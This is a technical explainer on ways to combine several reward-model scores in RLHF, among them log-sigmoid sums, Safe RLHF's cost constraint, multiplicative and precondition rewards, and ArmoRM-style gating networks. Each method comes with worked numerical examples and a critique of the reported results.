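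They count a response as good on attribute i if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is σ(zᵢ), where

zᵢ = rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y_ref)

Subtracting the reference's score is necessary because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed level, and a curved function would give different rankings at different levels.

Now assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each attribute is independent of the others. The probability that the response is good on all k attributes is then a product, and restricting π₀ to good responses multiplies each response's probability by it:

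π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · σ(z₁) · … · σ(z_k)

Training with a KL penalty leads to π₀(y | x) · exp(R / β). When β is 1, the two expressions match if exp(R) equals the product, which means

R(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(zᵢ)

Other values of β raise the product to the power 1/β, which strengthens or weakens the preference for good responses. Adding the logarithms makes the total behave like a logical AND, since the sum is high only if every probability in the product is high.

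The function log σ(z) is about −3.05 at z = −3, −0.69 at z = 0 and −0.05 at z = 3. Improving an attribute from −3 to 0 therefore adds 2.36 to the reward, while improving it from 0 to 3 adds only 0.64. An example from Wang and colleagues shows that this makes it harder for a strong attribute to compensate for a weak one. One response has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each of two attributes, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to exactly the same total. The log-sigmoid sum is the log of the product of the probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 for the second. With β = 1, training therefore multiplies the odds of the first response against the second by 1.8.

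The levelling-off also helps when there is only one attribute. If two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second against the first by 10, although a reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two responses that good. Training on the transformed scores multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

To test the rule, the team trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal like "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their scores. They repeated the training with different KL penalties and evaluated the policies with models not used in training. The log-sigmoid sum did better than the raw sum at every distance from the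 starting model. Policies trained on the raw sum usually declined in either helpfulness or harmlessness, and they got worse when they moved far from the starting model.

This is a direct comparison with a plain sum, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the AND-like behaviour. The transformation also gave better results when the team trained on one attribute at a time, so some of the joint improvement must come from not pushing individual scores very high. One of the judges was a larger reward model fitted to the same preference data, so it may have made some of the same mistakes as the smaller models.

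For ranking alone, the log-sigmoid sum seems to offer little benefit over a plain average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CSPF*, combined three existing reward models and measured how often the result agreed with human preferences. On comparisons from LM-Arena, a public site where people vote between model answers, the log-sigmoid sum reached 56.58% and a plain average of normalised scores reached 56.49%. On a second benchmark, they reached 59.54% and 58.93%. One of the three reward models did better alone, with 60.43% on the first benchmark and 60.24% on the second. All three were general-purpose models rather than specialised by attribute, so there was less reason to require a response to satisfy all of them.

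The developer has to supply a reference for every prompt, and it can be set too low or too high. If nearly every response beats the reference, the reward is flat and the policy has little to learn from. If nearly every response falls far below it, log σ(z) is almost equal to z and the rule is nearly a plain sum. In the example above, raising both references until the balanced response scores −5 on each attribute cuts its advantage from a factor of 1.8 to 1.06. The independence assumption can also fail, for instance when a judge marks an answer as unhelpful because it is harmful.

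### A limit on average harm

A developer may be able to say how much harm is acceptable without knowing how much helpfulness should offset a given amount of harm. *Safe RLHF* uses such a limit, with a reward model, R, for helpfulness and a separate cost model, C, for harmfulness. Preference pairs only compare responses, so they can't provide the meaningful zero that a limit on cost needs. Annotators therefore also labelled each response as safe or harmful, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Two extra terms in the cost model's loss push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

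Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so the developers settled for a limit on the average:

maximise E[R], subject to J_C = E[C] + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger d means the average cost must be lower. Safe RLHF enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets how heavily harm is currently penalised. The policy is trained to maximise R − λC, while a second update raises λ if the average cost is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under.

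At any one moment, this is a weighted sum with the same weights for every prompt. The difference from fixed weights is that training adjusts λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, gives the update as

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · J_C

where α is a learning rate and a moving average of recent costs supplies J_C. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and α is 0.1. A harmful but helpful response has R = 3 and C = 2, and a refusal has R = 1 and C = −1. The harmful response gets a reward of 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.8, and the refusal gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. If J_C is 3, the update adds 0.1 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.18 to ln λ, which raises λ to 0.72. The harmful response now gets 1.56 and the refusal 1.72, so one update reverses the ranking. Safe RLHF-V also divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, so the weights on helpfulness and harm add up to 1. Here the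 weight on harm rises from 0.38 to 0.42.

The reversal may not last. If the policy improves until J_C is −1, two more updates lower λ to 0.63, and the harmful response again gets a higher reward than the refusal. The limit permits this because it applies only to the average cost. With d = 0, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which is within the limit. The very safe responses offset the very harmful one, so Safe RLHF still allows compensation, but between responses in a batch rather than between attributes of a single response.

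Another drawback of sharing one multiplier across all prompts is that a batch with many dangerous requests raises λ for harmless requests as well. This increases the penalty on any innocent answer that the cost model wrongly marks as harmful.

Safe RLHF's developers found that, over three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, an early open model, the adjustable multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than combining the two scores with fixed weights. Later researchers have mostly changed the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit, and instead uses a limit that must hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment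 via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while it generates text.

### Multiplying by the essential scores

In a product, one factor near zero pulls down the whole reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, used a product to train SearchLLM, which writes answers from search results on the Chinese social platform RedNote. They divided the attribute scores, all between 0 and 1, into two groups. The "bottom-line" scores s₁, …, s_m cover factual grounding, basic quality and format. The "behavioural" scores cover qualities such as richness, conciseness and good use of evidence. The reward is

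R = B × U

where U is a weighted average of the behavioural scores and B is a slightly adjusted geometric mean of the bottom-line scores:

B = [Πᵢ (sᵢ + δ) / (1 + δ)]^(1/m), with δ = 0.01

Suppose there are three bottom-line scores. Answer A gets 1 on all of them and has U = 0.6. Answer B invents a fact, so it gets 1, 1 and 0, but it reads very well and has U = 0.95. A sum that gives half the weight to each group's average puts B ahead, 0.81 to 0.80. Under the product, A gets 0.6 because its factor is 1, and B gets 0.20 because its factor is (0.01 / 1.01)^(1/3) = 0.21.

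The constant δ makes the reward less sensitive to small differences between scores near zero. If a judge changes the failed score from 0 to 0.01, the factor rises from 0.21 to 0.27, whereas without δ it would rise from 0 to 0.22.

A drawback of taking the m-th root is that the penalty for one failure shrinks as the number of bottom-line scores grows. With six scores, a complete failure on one multiplies the reward by 0.46, and with ten, by 0.63. Wu and colleagues evaluated six bottom-line dimensions besides format. If each enters the formula separately, an answer that completely fails one of them but has perfect behavioural scores still beats an answer with perfect bottom-line scores and U = 0.4. The rule greatly reduces compensation, but it isn't the hard constraint that the term "bottom line" suggests.

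The team compared the product with a weighted sum of the same scores, starting both runs from the same fine-tuned model:

| Score after training | Starting model | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic quality (bottom line) | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Factual grounding (bottom line) | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Format (bottom line) | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Handling of queries | 0.917 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
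| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Richness | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The product did better than the weighted sum on everything except basic quality. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the weighted sum improving behavioural scores at the expense of bottom-line ones. Their final scores don't support that explanation, because the weighted sum raised all three bottom-line scores above the starting model's. The largest difference between the two policies is in the use of evidence, which is a behavioural score. The product may have helped for some other reason, or the sum's weights may have been poorly chosen.

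The scores in the table also come from the reward system that trained both policies. Human experts preferred the product-trained policy to several baselines in blind comparisons on 1,000 queries, which makes it less likely that the gains are an artefact of the scoring. In live tests on RedNote, the rate at which users had to search again fell by 2.81%, but the baseline was the model in production before reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show whether products work better than sums.

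The training algorithm can cancel the penalty. SearchLLM was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each query, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers in a group fail the bottom line to the same degree, they share the same B, and the division removes it. Training then rewards richness and readability in these failed answers as strongly as it would in good ones.

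### Correctness as a precondition

A precondition rule avoids that outcome by withholding all reward unless the response meets one requirement. Papers often call such a rule a gate, but it has nothing to do with a gating network like ArmoRM's. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, used one as a baseline for training a mathematical reasoning model with about 30 billion parameters:

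R = K × (w₁ + w₂Q + w₃S) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

K is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Q is another model's rating of the reasoning, from 0 to 1. S measures conciseness and falls from 1 towards 0.5 as the answer gets longer. With equal weights, the reward is zero for a wrong answer and at least half the maximum for a correct one, even if the answer is long and its reasoning is rated poorly.

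They compared this rule with GDPO, which combines the same three rewards by weighting them. The results below are averages over three sets of competition problems, with 50 attempts at each problem.

| Training reward (weights on correctness, reasoning, conciseness) | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| Weighted, 1:1:1 | 0.559 | 0.640 | 0.886 |
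| Weighted, 5:1:1 | 0.607 | 0.673 | 0.862 |
| Weighted, 25:1:1 | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Precondition rule, 1:1:1 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.799 |

The precondition rule was the only one of these rewards that improved accuracy. Even with 25 times as much weight on correctness, the weighted method's accuracy ended slightly below the starting model's, and with equal weights it collapsed. In a separate run, Jang and colleagues rewarded only conciseness, and only when the answer was correct. Conciseness rose to 0.813 and accuracy stayed at 0.711.

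GDPO, however, isn't a plain weighted sum. It standardises each reward within the group of answers to a problem before applying the weights. A modest difference in length then counts as much as the difference between right and wrong, although the raw conciseness score can't vary by more than 0.5. In a plain sum with equal weights, correctness would usually have had much more influence, so the precondition probably contributed less than the table suggests. The comparison also used only one training run per reward. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends making correctness a precondition once a policy starts to exploit a reward with several objectives, but that advice is based on one engineer's experience with small training runs.

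A precondition can leave the policy with nothing to learn from on hard problems, because if every answer in a group is wrong, every reward is zero. In groups of eight attempts, a policy that solves a problem 30% of the time will fail every attempt in about 6% of groups, while one that solves it 1% of the time will do so in 92%. A weighted sum still produces a signal in those groups, though it may only teach the policy to write shorter wrong answers.

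Some of the discarded signal would have been useful, since a wrong answer with one slip in an otherwise sound proof earns the same zero as a wild guess. In pilot runs, Jang and colleagues found that models trained on the quality of their reasoning became better teachers of mathematical ability than a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct, which they attributed to the more detailed feedback. A developer who expects many failures could therefore reward sound reasoning in every answer and reward conciseness only in correct ones.

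Adding more preconditions makes the shortage worse. If a response must pass three independent requirements before a fourth quality counts, and it has a 50% chance of passing each, the fourth quality affects the reward for only one response in eight. Jang and colleagues warn of the same problem in their method, which checks requirements in order of priority and trains the policy to imitate a specialist model for the first one the policy fails. With five ordered objectives, their policy kept about 90% of the specialist's gain in accuracy but ended slightly worse than the starting model at checking its work and at reasoning efficiently. They suggest reserving a minimum share of training for the later objectives or relaxing the earlier requirements.

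## How a gating network sets the weights for each prompt

In Llama 2, the prompt already affected how the scores were combined, but Meta had to flag prompts itself, and flagging a prompt removed helpfulness from its reward entirely. A gating network learns from preference pairs how much weight to give each score for a given prompt, so it can reduce a score's influence without removing it. The standard example is ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues released in June 2024.

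### Two prompts that need opposite weights

Suppose a lecturer writing a safety leaflet asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A second user asks the same question and adds that he wants to hurt his flatmate. Response A names the mixtures, and Response B declines to. For both prompts, A scores 0.3 higher than B on helpfulness and 0.4 lower on safety. A should get the higher reward for the lecturer, and B for the second user.

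If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, A's total lead over B is

0.3w − 0.4(1 − w) = 0.7w − 0.4

A scores higher only when w is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. The correct ranking requires w above 4/7 for the lecturer's prompt and below 4/7 for the flatmate prompt, so no fixed weights rank both pairs correctly. Fitting the weights to one pair of each kind doesn't help, because the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at w = 4/7, where the responses tie and the model gives each a 50% chance of winning. A gating network could set w to 0.8 for the lecturer's prompt, so that A leads by 0.16, and to 0.3 for the flatmate prompt, so that A trails by 0.19.

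A more complex formula wouldn't solve the problem either if it takes only the attribute scores as input. *Pragma-VL* (2026) describes a reward model for systems that handle images and text. A small network, the metavoter, computes the final reward from the model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The metavoter can learn nonlinear rules, such as ignoring helpfulness when harmlessness is low. But if A and B each get the same scores for the lecturer as for the other user, the metavoter has to rank them the same way for both users.

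The safety score is arguably at fault in this example, since it treats the two lists of mixtures alike although only one of the readers means harm. A safety score that took the user's purpose into account would remove the conflict. In other cases the scores are accurate but the priorities differ. A physicist who asks about gravity probably wants a more complex answer than a six-year-old does, so even a perfectly accurate complexity score doesn't determine whether more complexity is better.

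### Nineteen scores from a frozen backbone

ArmoRM's developers started with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a Bradley-Terry reward model built from Meta's Llama-3 8B. They froze its existing layers and attached 19 linear heads to its final hidden state, one for each attribute. Five heads predict the HelpSteer ratings and five predict the UltraFeedback ratings. Another five rate code on complexity, style, explanation, readability, and how well it follows the instructions. Three predict overall quality scores from other datasets, and only one covers safety.

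Training took very little compute because the backbone was frozen. The team ran each rated response through the network once, saved the hidden state, and fitted the heads by ordinary linear regression on a CPU. Each head has one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in Llama-3 8B's hidden state, so the 19 heads together have only about 78,000 weights.

The drawback is that a head can use only what the hidden state already encodes. The original model learned to predict which response people prefer, which did not specifically require it to keep information about, say, complexity in a form that a linear head could use. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this restriction in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* by training a Bradley-Terry head, the attribute heads and the shared backbone together, so that the ratings also shape the hidden state. They argue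 that a shortage of good rated data leaves attribute scores weak, which limits any reward built from them. This problem also affects a gating network, because it can only reweight those scores.

### A gate that takes only the prompt

ArmoRM's gating network takes as input the backbone language model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The backbone processes text from left to right, so this state can't depend on the response that follows. The backbone already computes it when scoring the response, so the gate adds almost no computation.

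The gating network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. By a rough count, that gives it 6.3 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the backbone's. It outputs 19 numbers called logits, z₁ to z₁₉, and a softmax function turns them into weights:

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax makes every weight positive and makes them add up to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three attributes give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

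Since the response doesn't affect the weights, a policy can't raise its reward by writing a response to shift them. This protection is incomplete in a multi-turn conversation, because ArmoRM treats all the earlier turns as part of the prompt, and the policy may have written half of them.

Each attribute score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, and the final reward is a weighted sum of attribute scores, so the reward is also a weighted sum of those 4,096 numbers. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model uses the same 4,096 weights for every prompt, whereas ArmoRM mixes a new set for each one. For this reason, *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying how reward models work internally, uses ArmoRM as a stress test. Many of the library's methods depend on finding a single direction in the hidden state that corresponds to higher reward, but in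 ArmoRM that direction changes with the prompt. For those methods, the library uses the plain average of the 19 heads as an approximation.

The softmax also can't produce negative weights, whereas a search over fixed weights, as in HelpSteer2, can choose a negative weight for any attribute. For the six-year-old's question about gravity, the gate can bring the weight on complexity close to zero, but it can't directly reward a simpler answer. The one exception is verbosity, which gets a negative coefficient outside the softmax.

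### How verbosity gets a negative coefficient

Most of ArmoRM's attribute scores rise with verbosity. If the gate simply mixed them with positive weights, the total would favour longer responses too. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a share of the verbosity score, r_verbose, from every attribute score before the gate's weights apply:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose

Each λᵢ is chosen so that the corrected score r′ᵢ has no correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. With Pearson correlation, λᵢ would be the slope of a line fitted to the original score against verbosity. If responses that score 0.1 higher on verbosity tend to score 0.04 higher on helpfulness, the λ for helpfulness would be 0.4. The paper uses Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings instead of values and has no such formula, so λᵢ has to be found by numerical search.

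Suppose λ is 0.4. Response A scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.70 for verbosity, while Response B scores 0.74 and 0.40. A's corrected helpfulness is 0.80 − 0.28 = 0.52, and B's is 0.74 − 0.16 = 0.58. The correction puts B ahead because A's original lead of 0.06 was smaller than the 0.12 expected from its extra verbosity.

To see what happens to verbosity in the final reward, substitute the corrected scores into the weighted sum:

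R = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose)

The verbosity score's own λ must be 1, because nothing else removes its correlation with itself, and this cancels it out of the sum. It then appears only in the corrections to the other attributes. Its coefficient is

−Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · λᵢ, summed over every attribute except verbosity

This is negative whenever the λs are positive, although the gate's outputs never are. It also changes with the prompt, because the gᵢ do. Suppose there are three other attributes, with a λ of 0.4 for helpfulness, 0.2 for correctness and 0.1 for safety:

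| Prompt | Helpfulness weight | Correctness weight | Safety weight | Coefficient on verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.31 |
| Request that invites a dangerous answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.14 |

ArmoRM multiplies the gate's output by a fixed matrix that holds the λs. In Wang, Xiong and colleagues' demonstration code, the resulting coefficient for verbosity is about −0.11 for a simple question about synonyms.

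The size of the length penalty depends on which other attributes matter for the prompt, not on whether the user wants a short answer. Someone who asks for a 2,000-word essay probably wants it to be helpful, so the gate may put most of its weight on helpfulness, which has the largest length penalty (λ) in this example. The gate can reduce the overall penalty only by moving weight to attributes with a smaller λ, even if they matter less for the essay.

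The correction removes each attribute's correlation with verbosity separately, over one dataset, UltraFeedback. The final reward mixes the attributes in different proportions for different prompts, so it can still correlate with verbosity, positively or negatively, especially on prompts unlike those in UltraFeedback.

### What the gate trains on

Once the heads were ready, Wang and colleagues froze them as well and trained only the gating network. They used the Bradley-Terry loss with one extra number, the scale β:

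L = −log σ(β · (R⁺ − R⁻))

R⁺ and R⁻ are the final rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. This β is separate from the one that sets the penalty for drifting in the policy objective. It is needed because attribute scores run from about 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, so the two rewards rarely differ by more than 1. Without β, even a difference of 1 would give a predicted probability of only 0.73, and a more typical difference of 0.02 would give 0.505. The team started β at 100, which turns a difference of 0.02 into a probability of 0.88, and let training adjust it from there. Multiplying every reward by β doesn't change how responses rank, so the formula for ArmoRM's final score omits it.

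The training data came from ten preference datasets with about a million pairs in total. The largest were UltraFeedback (340,000 pairs), the Prometheus 2 judgements (200,000) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (157,000). The rest included 93,000 pairs from Reddit discussions (the SHP dataset), 80,000 from step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, 50,000 about code and 37,000 from HelpSteer. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, or about ten passes through the data. It used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve. Because the team had saved the hidden states in advance, training took less than ten minutes on a single NVIDIA A6000 GPU.

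The gate had relatively few examples from which to learn when safety should count heavily. Only Anthropic's data and a set from the PKU-SafeRLHF project focus mainly on safety. Together they make up less than a fifth of the pairs, and many of Anthropic's pairs are about helpfulness instead.

More than a third of the gate's training pairs are converted UltraFeedback or HelpSteer ratings, which ArmoRM's heads also learned to predict. The gate can do well on these pairs by learning the conversion rule, such as a plain average of UltraFeedback's aspects, so they provide little information about how people's priorities vary with the prompt. Pairs in which somebody compared two responses directly are more informative.

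### How one preference pair changes the weights

For a single pair, let dᵢ be the chosen response's score on attribute i minus the rejected response's, after the verbosity correction. The chosen response's lead under the current weights gⱼ is m = Σⱼ gⱼdⱼ = g·d, and the predicted probability that the chosen response wins is p = σ(βm).

Start with how the loss responds to the lead:

∂L/∂m = −β(1 − p)

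Next comes how the lead responds to one logit. Because the weights must add up to 1, raising zᵢ raises gᵢ at the expense of all the others. The derivative of gᵢ with respect to zᵢ is gᵢ(1 − gᵢ), and the derivative of any other gⱼ is −gᵢgⱼ. Multiplying each derivative by the matching dⱼ and adding them up gives

∂m/∂zᵢ = gᵢdᵢ − gᵢ Σⱼ gⱼdⱼ = gᵢ(dᵢ − m)

By the chain rule, the slope of the loss is the product of the two:

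∂L/∂zᵢ = −β(1 − p) · gᵢ · (dᵢ − g·d)

Training moves each logit against its slope, so an attribute gains weight when dᵢ is larger than m. In other words, it gains weight when it separates the chosen response from the rejected one better than the current mixture does. Ranking the pair correctly isn't enough. Take an invented example with three attributes and β = 100:

| Attribute | Current weight gᵢ | Score difference dᵢ | dᵢ − m | Push on the logit |
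|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.002 | −0.02 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.038 | +0.26 |
| Safety | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.052 | −0.24 |

The mixture scores the chosen response 0.012 higher than the rejected one, which gives p = 0.77. Helpfulness also scores the chosen response higher, but its weight falls slightly because its difference, 0.01, is smaller than the mixture's. The three adjustments add up to zero, as they always do under a softmax. In the logistic regression used to fit fixed weights, each weight moves according to its own score difference, so one can rise without another falling.

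The factor 1 − p works as it does in logistic regression. Because of the factor gᵢ, a weight that has fallen close to zero barely changes, even if its attribute would now be useful. This matters more for gates that discard attributes altogether. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes Muhakim, a reward model for Turkish legal text with five attribute heads and a gate much like ArmoRM's. The gate is meant to favour accuracy about statutes for regulatory questions, and the quality of case-law citations for questions about precedent. For each prompt, it keeps only the largest weights and sets the others to zero. Under the formula above, an attribute with a weight of zero gets no update from that pair, so it can recover only through what the gate learns from other prompts.

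One network computes the logits for a million pairs, so the gate cannot choose weights for each pair separately. If it could, it would put all the weight on the attribute with the largest dᵢ, because a weighted average of the dᵢ cannot exceed the largest one. Instead, prompts with similar hidden states get similar weights, and the gradients from their pairs partly cancel. In the example of the household cleaners, the lecturer's pair favours more weight on helpfulness and the other user's pair favours more weight on safety. Fixed weights settle at the compromise of 4/7. The gate can give more weight to helpfulness for the lecturer and to safety for the other user, if the hidden state distinguishes a leaflet from a threat.

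ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench with its gating network, compared with 84.9 using fixed weights fitted to the same data. However, a gated reward is still a weighted sum for any one prompt, so a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. With weights of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on helpfulness, a response that trails by 0.4 on safety still wins if it leads by more than 0.93 on helpfulness. Only a weight of zero on helpfulness would prevent this, and a softmax never outputs exactly zero.

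### Mixing distributions of scores

A single score per attribute can hide disagreement among raters. If half the raters give a response 0.1 for helpfulness and the other half give it 0.9, a head trained on squared error predicts 0.5, the same score it would predict for a response that everyone rated 0.5. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) proposed QRM, a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each attribute.

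QRM describes each distribution by its quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for instance, is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. To estimate it, quantile regression adds a loss of 0.9 for each unit by which a prediction is too low, but only 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high. The total loss is smallest when 90% of the ratings lie below the prediction. Dorka started from the same frozen backbone as ArmoRM and used the same 19 attributes. For each attribute, he fitted 19 linear heads, one for each quantile from 0.05 to 0.95, or 361 in all. To limit computation, he used at most 60,000 ratings per attribute. He also reused ArmoRM's verbosity penalties.

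QRM's gating network resembles ArmoRM's and likewise takes only the prompt as input. It applies the same weight to every quantile of an attribute:

Q_mix(τ) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · Qᵢ(τ)

Here Qᵢ(τ) is the τ quantile of attribute i. To train the gate, Dorka took the mean of the combined distribution as the response's reward and applied the Bradley-Terry loss to it. He used the same ten datasets as ArmoRM's developers, and QRM scored 0.4 points higher than ArmoRM on RewardBench.

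Averaging quantiles doesn't produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka describes the result as one. Suppose a response is certain to score 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and the two weights are equal. Averaging the quantiles gives a reward that is certain to be 0.5, while a mixture would put half the probability at 0.8 and half at 0.2. The average represents a single judge who weighs both qualities, whereas the mixture represents a population in which half the people care only about helpfulness and half only about safety. The mixture seems closer to what Dorka wanted, since his aim was to represent conflicting values.

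The difference doesn't affect the gate's training, because both distributions have a mean of 0.5. It does affect Dorka's intended use of the extra information, which was to penalise responses that some people might find terrible. He replaced the reward r with −exp(−λr), averaged over the distribution, where λ now sets how heavily low rewards count. With λ = 5, the certain reward of 0.5 gets −0.08 and the true mixture gets −0.19, so averaging the quantiles makes the response look much less risky.

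### Routing by task and combining representations

ArmoRM uses one backbone to score every kind of response. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) reports evidence against this design from a small experiment with three kinds of mostly Chinese prompts. A reward model trained only on roleplay agreed with human preferences on 56.7% of roleplay pairs. Adding training data from casual chat and text creation lowered agreement to 52.0%. The other two kinds of prompt showed the same pattern.

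One design uses a router, a small classifier trained in advance to recognise five kinds of task, to send each input to one of five reward models. The router is a gating network that makes an all-or-nothing choice, but it selects a whole reward model instead of setting weights on attributes. If it misclassifies a factual question as casual chat, the wrong model scores the response.

Quan built each task's reward model in three phases, starting from Qwen-1.8B-Chat, a small open model:

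1. He trained the whole model on 60% of the human preference pairs for that task.
2. He made a copy for each relevant capability, such as empathy or conversational sense, and trained it with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Baidu's Ernie Bot supplied the labels. It judged each pair twice with the order of the responses swapped, and Quan discarded the pairs on which it changed its mind.
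3. He removed the part of each copy that outputs a score, joined the copies' internal representations into one long list of numbers, and trained a two-layer network to turn that list into a reward, using the remaining 40% of the human pairs.

Combining representations keeps information that a single score per capability would discard. Quan expected the capabilities to be related in ways that a network could learn from the representations. Since the representations describe the response as well as the prompt, a capability's influence can also change from one response to another. However, the model has no attribute weights to inspect, and a more empathetic response is not guaranteed to get a higher reward.

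For roleplay, agreement with human preferences on held-out pairs rose from 56% after the initial training to 68% at the end. Some of that gain may come from the extra 40% of the human pairs that the model saw only after the initial training. Each task took about 80 hours on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, roughly eight times as long as an ordinary reward model of the same size, and Ernie Bot's labels cost about $3,000. ArmoRM's gate took minutes to train because the rest of the model was frozen.

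### Mixing preference probabilities

All the gates so far combine scores or representations first and predict a preference afterwards. Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, reverse the order. They extend DPO to a policy made of K experts. Each expert k has its own reward function. If dₖ is the chosen response's lead according to expert k, the two approaches predict its chance of winning as

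mixing scores: σ(Σₖ wₖ(x) · dₖ)

mixing probabilities: Σₖ wₖ(x) · σ(dₖ)

Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.9 and scores Response A 1 point above Response B, while another has a weight of 0.1 and scores B 10 points above A. Mixing the scores puts A behind by 0.1 points (0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1), which gives it a 48% chance of winning. Mixing the probabilities gives A a 66% chance, because the second expert can change the result by at most 10 percentage points, however large its score gap. If the experts represent groups of people, mixing probabilities is the natural choice, since nine people out of ten mildly prefer A. If they represent attributes such as helpfulness and safety, mixing scores may be better, since a very serious safety problem can then outweigh a slight gain in helpfulness.

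Mixed probabilities don't always correspond to any ranking. Three equal groups might rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, all with strong preferences. Then about two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, so no set of single scores can reproduce the majorities. Bohne and colleagues still need one reward per response for their training objective, and they define it as

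r(x, y) = log Σₖ wₖ(x) · exp(rₖ(x, y))

This formula behaves like a soft maximum. With equal weights, a response with expert rewards of 4 and 0 gets 3.3, while one with 2.5 and 2.5 gets 2.5. A plain average would rank the balanced response higher. Unlike the log-sigmoid sum, which acts like a logical AND, this formula acts more like an OR. It suits combining rewards for different tasks or tastes, but would be a poor way to combine helpfulness with safety.

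To train the gate, the method first works out how much credit each expert deserves for a pair. Let σₖ be the probability that expert k gave to the chosen response and P the probability that the mixture gave it. Expert k's share of the credit is

qₖ = wₖσₖ / P

The gate then learns to output weights close to these shares. If two experts have equal weights and gave the chosen response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The push on each logit is qₖ − wₖ, which equals wₖ(σₖ − P) / P, so an expert gains weight when it predicted the choice better than the mixture did. This closely resembles the formula for ArmoRM's gate, except that it measures an expert's performance by a probability instead of a score difference.

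Mix-DPO uses weights that are fixed across prompts and updates them by averaging the experts' shares over all pairs, while MoE-DPO uses a gating network. Bohne and colleagues tested both on GPT-2, a 2019 model. They tested MoE-DPO on prompts for film and book reviews, with a linear gate that could initially tell the two apart about 65% of the time. Letting the gate keep learning raised the average sentiment score of the book reviews from 0.709 to 0.734, compared with 0.648 for ordinary DPO, but made no real difference to the film reviews. In the Mix-DPO test, three experts were supposed to specialise in sentiment, informativeness and grammar. Their average shares on the matching kinds of pair began at a third each and ended at 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, so they specialised very little by that measure.

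*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of mixture to reward models. It proves that if the population contains groups with different preferences, the loss of a single Bradley-Terry model can't fall below a certain level, however large the model is, and that this level rises as the groups disagree more. MiCRo therefore learns several reward heads and a gate together, from preference pairs alone. Without attribute ratings, the heads have no names, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one measures. The loss also includes a penalty for uneven weights, to keep one head from getting most of the weight. The penalty is less necessary in ArmoRM, whose loss omits it, because the ratings already give each head a fixed meaning.

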